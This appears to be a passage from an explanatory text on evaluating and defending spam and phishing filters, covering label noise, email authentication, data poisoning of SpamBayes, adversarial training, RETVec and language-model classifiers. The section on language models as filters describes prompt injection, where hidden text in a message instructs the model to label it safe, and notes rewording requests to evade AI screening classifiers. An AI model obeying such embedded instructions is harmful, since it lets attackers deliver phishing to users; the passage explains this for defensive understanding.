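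On a test with 3.3% wrong labels, a classifier that was always right would score 96.7%. One that scores 98% must have reproduced some of the mistakes, perhaps because the training labels contain the same ones. Differences of about one percentage point between high scores may reflect how well each classifier has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes. Such errors, like those users make when labelling their own mail, can hide which of two good classifiers is better.

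Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks were more prone to this. On the ImageNet pictures with wrong labels, smaller networks often did better than larger ones once the labels were corrected. If such pictures had been about six percentage points more common in the test, the small network ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50. In the actual test, the larger network stayed ahead after the labels were corrected, so the finding is more a warning about noisier data than evidence that published rankings were wrong.

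Audits of the tests used for language models have found similar problems. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or an ambiguous question. In virology, however, 57% of the questions they checked had an error, so a model's score in that subject meant very little, and the overall average did not reveal this.

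Wrong labels can also conceal a classifier's own mistakes. When a model scores 95% on an old test, some of the missing 5% may be real errors that people blame on a faulty answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed or corrected the faulty questions in parts of fifteen popular benchmarks. Leading models at the time still made mistakes on some of the cleaned tests, including simple arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren.

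### When an average is the right measure

It is still hard to compare filters without averages. Cormack argues that standard measures are useful for this, as long as improving the measure does not replace the aim of finding the most suitable filter. He also objects to dismissing a test because its assumptions are unrealistic, since every experiment has limiting assumptions and rejecting every experiment would leave only testimonials and personal impressions. He thinks it is more sensible to find out how much each assumption matters, as TREC's organisers did when they delayed the correct answers.

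The Kenwood incident shows how much harm one false alarm can do, but it can't show how often false alarms lead to armed responses or whether another system would do better. Answering either question requires counting cases and calculating a rate.

For some tasks, the average error rate is enough to judge a system. If every error does about the same harm and the harms add up, the total harm is the number of items times the error rate times the harm of one error. Missed advertising spam is close to this case. Someone who is sent 10,000 such messages a year and takes two seconds to delete each one that gets through will spend 200 seconds a year on them if the filter catches 99%, and 20 seconds if it catches 99.9%. It matters little which messages get through. Cormack therefore considers the false negative rate a suitable measure for most spam, with exceptions for viruses and phishing.

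He is more cautious about the false positive rate, accepting it only as a first approximation. Lost legitimate messages, he writes, are rare events with "causes and consequences that defeat statistical inference". Saving three minutes a year with the better filter would not make up for missing one message from a spouse who needed help.

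## How deployed filters are kept working

Mail providers keep email usable by combining several checks, because spammers can fool any single classifier. A provider checks which domain sent a message, how that sender has behaved before, what the message contains and where its links lead. A spammer who finds wording that gets past the content classifier still has to pass the other checks, and may have to find new wording when the provider retrains the classifier.

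Suppose a criminal sends a message asking its reader to confirm a bank account with Western Union, the money-transfer company. The criminal could forge the company's real address or use the lookalike domain "vvesternunion.biz". The email provider's first check, authentication, treats these two cases very differently.

### Checking which domain sent a message

The original rules of email let senders put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now work together to expose forgeries.

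With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. SPF checks only the return address that servers use for delivery failures, which readers don't normally see. A criminal can put their own domain there and still write Western Union's in the "From" line. SPF also fails some legitimate mail, because a forwarded message may arrive from a server that isn't on the original sender's list.

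DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to a message. The sending server computes it from the text and parts of the header with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies it with a public key published by the domain's owner. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the signed parts since. It usually survives forwarding but breaks if a mailing list adds a line at the bottom. By itself, DKIM doesn't stop a criminal from signing with the key of an unrelated domain.

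DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a request that receivers reject failing mail, send it to spam or take no action. A message with a forged Western Union address would fail DMARC, but it may still be delivered if the owner has asked for no action for fear of losing genuine mail.

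Authentication establishes which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. A criminal who owns "vvesternunion.biz" can publish a server list, a key and a policy for it. Messages from that domain then correctly pass all three checks, because they do come from it.

### Phishing from a genuine Google address

In December 2025, criminals sent phishing mail from google.com, a domain that most people and filters trust. Check Point's *Phishing Campaign Leverages Trusted Google Cloud Automation Capabilities to Evade Detection* describes 9,394 messages sent to about 3,200 customers over 14 days. All came from one address, which ThaiCERT's *New Phishing Campaign Abuses Google Cloud Features to Send Highly Convincing Emails* (2026) gives as noreply-application-integration@google.com.

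The criminals appear to have used Google Cloud Application Integration, a service businesses use to automate routine work, including sending notifications to any address they choose. They had not broken into Google. The messages copied the style of Google's own notices and announced a voicemail or a shared file. Fox News explains that SPF and DMARC did not stop the messages because Google's own infrastructure had sent them.

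The link in each message led first to a page on storage.cloud.google.com, which also looked trustworthy. That page forwarded the visitor to googleusercontent.com, where a fake CAPTCHA blocked automated security scanners but let people through. The visitor then reached a false Microsoft login page on a non-Microsoft domain.

Google told Check Point that it had blocked several campaigns of this kind and added protections against the method. Check Point sells email security, and its figures do not show how many messages reached an inbox or how many people typed in a password. The campaign is still clear evidence that authentication can work correctly and make a phishing message look more credible.

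This case also shows why adding layers can help less than expected. Authentication, sender reputation and link reputation shared a weakness, because all three trusted Google. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of phishing messages. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of the messages get past all three. But if 1% of phishing messages come through a trusted service that all three checks accept, about 1.1% get through, more than ten times as many.

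A password manager, a much simpler tool, did not share that weakness. Fox News notes that it will not fill in a Microsoft password on a page outside Microsoft's domains. It compares the page's domain with the stored one, so a convincing imitation of the page makes no difference.

### Reputation, wording and links

After a message from "vvesternunion.biz" passes authentication, the provider looks up the sender's record. Reputation systems keep histories of servers, domains and links, so they can stop a newly worded message from a server that sent spam yesterday. They have little history to use if the domain is new. Treating every new domain as suspicious would stop more criminals but would also hurt legitimate new businesses.

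Criminals can also exploit someone else's good reputation. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each agent received a differently worded enquiry about a different property, from a different real mailbox, and eventually an invitation to a video meeting. In one case, the meeting link was a genuine google.com address that redirected to an unrelated site, so it passed reputation checks. None of the senders had written before, but an agent can hardly treat that as a warning sign, since the same is true of new clients.

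Content classifiers, the next layer, can catch a familiar fraud from an unknown sender, but rewording and added words can mislead them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google researcher, explains that Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and some undisclosed methods. Adding innocent words that lower the linear classifier's score may have little effect on the neural network's, so a spammer has to find changes that fool both.

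Spammers also look for differences between what the classifiers process and what Gmail displays. Bursztein recalls a spammer who noticed that when a message contained several versions of the same part, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer put the names of many reputable domains in the first version, where no reader would see them.

Link checks can catch a message whose text is harmless. A scanner opens the linked page and looks for signs of fraud, such as a copied login form. But the page's owner can use a CAPTCHA to keep the scanner out, as in the Google Cloud campaign, or add the fake form only after the mail is delivered. Checking the page again when the reader clicks can catch a form added late, but a CAPTCHA can still block the scanner.

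A provider can also make all these layers harder to study by limiting how often each account or internet address can test the system. Bursztein recommends such limits but adds that they have created a market for fake accounts and internet addresses, because each extra one lets a spammer run more tests.

### Retraining on new mail

If the Western Union message reaches inboxes anyway, some recipients will report it. The provider can learn from their reports about spam that every automatic check missed, but too late to help anyone who has already responded. It can then add the message, labelled as spam, to the training data for the next version of its classifiers.

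Retraining the filter is the main remedy for changes in the mail, whether or not spammers made them to evade it. The sooner a provider retrains, the less time a successful disguise works. But fast retraining leaves little time to check the new labels, which anyone who can send mail or press a "not spam" button can influence.

Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how far any succeeded. If such reports entered training unchecked, the classifier would learn to deliver similar messages. Reports can also harm innocent senders, for example when a business arranges complaints against a competitor, so he advises against penalising anyone based on reports alone.

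His first safeguard is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or addresses can supply. Before switching to a new classifier, the provider should run it alongside the old one on the same mail and investigate large differences. The new classifier must also correctly classify a curated set of known attacks and normal messages. This test would show if the classifier had started to deliver an old fraud, but not if it had become worse at handling a kind of mail missing from the set.

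### How 1% of the training mail can ruin a filter

False reports are one form of poisoning, which means corrupting the data a classifier learns from. An attacker can also poison a filter with correctly labelled mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that sorts messages into spam, legitimate and "unsure". Their attacker wanted the filter to block so much legitimate mail that its user would switch it off, letting ordinary spam through.

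An attacker can send messages that contain an entire dictionary. The user or the filter correctly labels these messages as spam because they are unwanted, and the next round of training treats every word in them as one that occurs in spam.

A simplified example shows why a few messages are enough. Suppose a filter trains on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "warehouse" occurs in 5 of the spams and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.25, so it counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. After the filter trains on 101 dictionary messages as spam, the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spams, or about 2.1%, compared with 0.4% of legitimate messages. The ratio is now about 5, so the word counts as evidence of spam. A common word changes much less. If "meeting" had occurred in 125 spams and 500 legitimate messages, its ratio would rise from 0.25 to only 0.44.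 But most legitimate messages contain some uncommon words, and the attack raises the ratios of all those words at once.

Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on the SpamBayes filter, using the public TREC email collection. They filled the attack messages with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. These words include slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

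When its messages made up 2% of the mail, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so a limit on message length would have hindered it. One per cent of the mail is also far more messages at a big provider than in one office. Gmail blocks about 14 billion messages a day, and 1% of that would be about 140 million.

A second attack needs less mail because it is meant to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages and a mailbox of 5,000. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed its classification in 60% of cases.

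They also tested two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each new message affects the filter before accepting it for training. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares their errors on 50 other messages. Every dictionary message made the filters misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message increased that number by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those figures removed all the dictionary messages and no ordinary ones. However, RONI could not detect the attack on a single bid, because that attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet.

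The other defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training, on the assumption that the attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, the filter labelled almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

### More recent evidence on poisoning

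Researchers now treat poisoning as an optimisation problem. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study an attacker who adds a fixed number of examples, with labels set in advance, to somebody else's training data:

choose P to maximise loss(clean data, w*)

where w* = the weights w that minimise loss(clean data + P, w) + λ × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

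Here P is the set of added examples, and the λ term is a common penalty that discourages large weights. The problem is hard because the attacker has to predict how each possible P would change the outcome of training.

The attacks made the classifier's predictions worse on most of eight data sets, but it was difficult to prove that any attack was the worst possible. A defender whose classifier withstands every known attack therefore can't conclude that no stronger one exists. However, the attacker in this model has the clean training data, which a spammer usually doesn't have.

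Poisoning also matters for classifiers that start from models trained on web data. *SAGE* (2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that someone could have bought expired web domains still listed in a collection such as LAION-400M and so controlled 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports earlier findings that larger language models can learn harmful behaviour from fairly small shares of poisoned data in some settings, but that the strength of attacks varies greatly with the training procedure and the model's design.

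*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists later defences, including removing unusual examples and using a small trusted data set to guide training. Removing unusual examples could discard the first legitimate messages of a new kind, which a filter most needs to learn from. A trusted set avoids this if people keep it up to date.

These studies show that poisoning works in experiments and that attackers could access some training data. There is much less evidence from live mail systems. The four attempts on Gmail are well documented, but they happened eight years ago, and Google's safeguards may have stopped them all.

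### Training against the worst allowed change

Retraining on yesterday's disguises leaves the filter a step behind. Adversarial training tries to prepare a classifier for disguises before they arrive. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on messages as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses that an opponent could cause:

worst-case loss = (1/n) × [max ℓ(f(x₁ + d), y₁) + … + max ℓ(f(xₙ + d), yₙ)]

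As before, f is the classifier, x is a message's features, y is its label and ℓ is the loss. Each maximum is over all changes *d* that the designer allows, such as adding at most seven words. Training alternates between finding the allowed change that most increases the loss on each message and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the changed messages.

In an earlier example, a message had spam odds of 100 to 1, and adding seven words, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.7, cut the odds to about 8 to 1. A common measure of loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 for the original message and 0.11 for the padded one. Ordinary training on the original message would therefore barely change the classifier, but adversarial training on the padded one would still lower the weights of words that a spammer can easily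 add.

Words such as "meeting" are useful evidence that a message is honest. If the filter gives them less weight so that spammers can't exploit them, it will also block more of the honest messages that contain them.

Finding the worst change can also take a lot of computation. For a filter that adds up weights, designers can simply pick the seven most helpful words. For a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, and there are about 190 quadrillion ways to choose seven words from a list of 1,000. Designers therefore have to use an approximate search, which may miss the worst change.

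elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, measured the benefit and the cost on a spam filter. They used a simpler method, in which a second program detects altered messages and adds them to the training data. Their neural filter was 98% accurate on ordinary Enron mail but only 69.7% accurate on a test set in which some messages had words replaced by synonyms. After three rounds of retraining, its accuracy on that set was 96.4%.

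Its accuracy on the original training mail fell from 99.55% to as low as 97.81%, which means nearly five times as many errors. A second version of the method penalised changes to the weights that had mattered most for the original mail. It kept its accuracy on that mail but reached only 88.0% on the altered set. elShehaby and colleagues call the difference between the two versions insignificant, which is hard to accept because the gap is eight points and repeated runs varied by little more than one point.

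The same program produced the altered messages for training and testing, so the result does not show how well the filter would catch messages disguised in a different way. Adversarial training is not designed to protect against changes outside the chosen set. The retrained Go programs, for instance, still lost to newly trained attackers.

### RETVec and disguised spelling

This approach works better against disguised spelling, because designers can list most of the ways to misspell a word. Many neural text classifiers first divide a text into words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. They split a misspelling such as "vi4gra" into unfamiliar pieces and lose the evidence that the original word would have provided.

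*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's replacement for this step. RETVec converts each of a word's first 16 characters into 24 binary digits, so it can represent letters from any alphabet without a vocabulary. A small neural network then turns these digits into 256 numbers. Google trained the network on words from 157 languages and on copies with characters randomly inserted, deleted, substituted or swapped. The network learned to give altered versions of a word similar numbers, so "vi4gra" should end up near "viagra".

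Google (2023) announced that putting RETVec into Gmail's spam classifier had improved spam detection by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the use of its specialised processors by 83%. The 38% is the share of previously missed spam that the new version caught. In their own test, Bursztein and colleagues found that the share of all spam caught rose by only about 0.51 percentage points, at a false positive rate of 0.80%. Together, the 38% and the 0.51 points imply that the classifier had missed about 1.3% of spam before the change and missed about 0.8% after it.

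That is a substantial gain for a system that handles billions of messages. The figures come from Google's private test data, so outsiders can't check them. The 0.80% false positive rate is also sixteen times the 0.05% that Google claimed for Gmail as a whole in 2015. The test mail may have been unusually difficult, or other layers of the filter may let through much of the legitimate mail that this classifier would block.

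Public tests show that RETVec gives only partial protection. On a news-sorting task, three programs that alter individual characters fooled a classifier using a common vocabulary method in 71.3% of attempts, and one using RETVec in 44.8%. Missing letters caused RETVec the most trouble. RETVec was built to recognise altered spellings, so it can't be expected to help when a spammer rewrites the whole message in correct English.

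### Language models as filters

A scammer who writes fluently still has to ask the reader for something, and a language model can classify a message by that request. In the campaign against estate agents, the wording differed every time, but every conversation led to the same meeting invitation. Proofpoint, the security company that described the campaign, argues that filters should therefore judge a message by what the sender wants the reader to do, and it sells a filter of this kind. Its argument is plausible, but we can't tell from its examples how often such a filter is right.

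Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) collected 3,300 real emails for *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* and had a language model write six variants of each, making 23,100 emails in total. Two models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, then labelled each email as phishing, spam or valid, using either the subject and text alone or those plus the sender, links and attachment names. In the table, an F₁ score of 1 is perfect.

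| Model and information | F₁ for phishing | F₁ for spam | Phishing labelled valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 0.893 | 0.387 | 1,190 |
| Qwen, all information | 0.917 | 0.310 | 882 |
| Gemini, text only | 0.939 | 0.428 | 33 |
| Gemini, all information | 0.958 | 0.383 | 13 |

Gemini missed very little phishing, but both models classified most of the spam as valid mail. A model can infer the deceptive purpose of phishing from the text, but much spam is just unwanted ordinary advertising. The extra information made the models more likely to treat advertising as legitimate. One supposed phishing email was a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so some of the models' apparent errors were correct classifications.

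Gemini labelled 398 valid emails as phishing when given only the text, and 215 when given all the information. There were 23,100 emails in total, so 215 errors is a false positive rate of at least 0.9%, which is far too high for a filter that deletes what it flags. Qwen made only 29 such errors from the text alone, but it missed far more phishing than Gemini.

The test probably overstates how well the models detect phishing. When Toth and colleagues generated variants of phishing emails, they allowed only invented or lookalike sender domains, because they assumed that SPF would catch forged official ones. The sender's domain was therefore a much better clue than it would have been in the Google Cloud campaign.

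Cost is another obstacle. In 2024 a language model could reword a spam message for about 0.17 cents. If classifying a message cost the same, running a model on the 14.4 billion messages that Gmail blocks each day would cost about $24 million a day. This is only a rough estimate, because prices have changed since and Google runs its own models. To save money, a provider might run cheaper checks first and use the language model only for doubtful cases. If 1% of the messages reached the model, running it would cost about $240,000 a day.

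Smaller models are an alternative. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 4.5 million parameters to imitate a larger one, using phishing written by people and by language models. On mixed mail, its F₁ score was within 1 to 2.5 points of much larger models' scores, and it ran 80% to 95% faster. A large model, however, can generate an explanation of its verdict for the recipient. The paper describes an earlier system based on GPT-4 that did this but required heavy computation and depended on an outside company.

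Language models also have a weakness that older filters lack. A naive Bayes filter can only count the words in a message. A language model receives both the provider's instructions and the message as text, and it may follow an instruction in the message to label it as safe. The sender can hide that instruction from the reader in the same way as other invisible text. Providers can remove hidden text, mark clearly where the message begins and ends, and prevent the model's verdict from overruling the other checks. These measures make the attack harder, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore every such instruction. Toth and colleagues tested reworded versions of ordinary emails, so their scores do not measure this risk. People who want a forbidden answer from an AI system can likewise keep rewording the question to get past the classifier that screens requests.

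### Passing doubtful mail to people

A filter can leave uncertain cases to a person by using two thresholds. It delivers messages that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one and leaves the rest for review. SpamBayes does this with its "unsure" label.

The costs of errors determine how wide the middle range should be. Let *p* be the probability that a message is spam and *r* the cost of having a person check it. If the person is always right, checking is worthwhile when *r* is lower than the expected cost of either automatic decision:

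*r* < (1 − *p*) × C_FP and *r* < *p* × C_FN

If blocking a legitimate message carries a penalty of 10 and delivering a spam message carries a penalty of 1, a check with a penalty of 0.2 is worthwhile for any message with a 20% to 98% probability of being spam. If the check's penalty is 0.5, the range shrinks to 50% to 95%. If it is more than about 0.91, no message is worth checking.

Human reviewers make mistakes, and they see only the messages that the filter could not classify confidently. If a well-calibrated filter gives messages a 95% chance of being spam, blocking them is wrong one time in twenty, so a tired reviewer who misjudges one in ten would do worse. Deferring to a person helps most when that person has information the filter lacks. An accountant who can phone a supplier about a changed bank account can judge the request much better than a stranger who sees only the email.

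The volume of mail also limits human review. In an organisation that receives a million messages a day, a filter that can't confidently classify 1% of them leaves 10,000 for people to check. At 20 seconds each, that is about 56 hours of work, enough to occupy seven people full-time. If an attack or an unfamiliar kind of mail raises the share to 5%, the organisation suddenly needs 35 people. Waymo's remote staff faced the same difficulty when the traffic lights failed. Reviewers who are asked to work faster will check less carefully.

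Most providers therefore leave the check to recipients, who know what mail they are expecting. But recipients also have limited patience. Nelson and colleagues observed that too much "unsure" mail is almost as troublesome as too many errors, since a filter that was unsure about everything would save its user no time. Similarly, people learn to ignore warnings that they see on a lot of harmless mail.

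### When Gmail skipped some of its checks

On 24 January 2026, many Gmail users received such warnings at once. Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes, starting at 13:02 UTC, according to Google's incident report (2026). Affected messages carried a banner stating that Gmail "hasn't scanned this message for spam, unverified senders, or harmful software". Google advised users to be "extra diligent" while engineers looked for the cause.

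A Gmail component that analyses incoming mail failed briefly, and other parts of the system resent their requests. Retrying normally hides short faults from users. But if every failed request leads to three more attempts, a struggling service can receive four times its usual load, and the extra failures cause further retries. In this case, the retries overwhelmed several systems for hours after the original error had passed, even though spammers had not found a new way to disguise their mail and the classifiers had not become less accurate.

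Automated monitoring alerted engineers ten minutes after the trouble began. They added computing capacity, switched off some functions and limited retries. Google has since planned to make the spam system drop less important work first when it is overloaded.

During the fault, Gmail could either hold unscanned mail back or deliver it with a warning. It mostly delivered the mail, with delays that Google puts at ten minutes or less. Even so, TechSpot reports complaints from users whose one-time login codes had expired by the time they arrived.

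The incident report does not state how many messages went unscanned or how many harmful ones reached an inbox. Gmail normally blocks almost 10 million messages a minute, or about 2.9 billion in the time the fault lasted. If 1% of those had got through, users would have received 29 million more bad messages that day, about twice the number that the 99.9% claim implies get through on a normal day.
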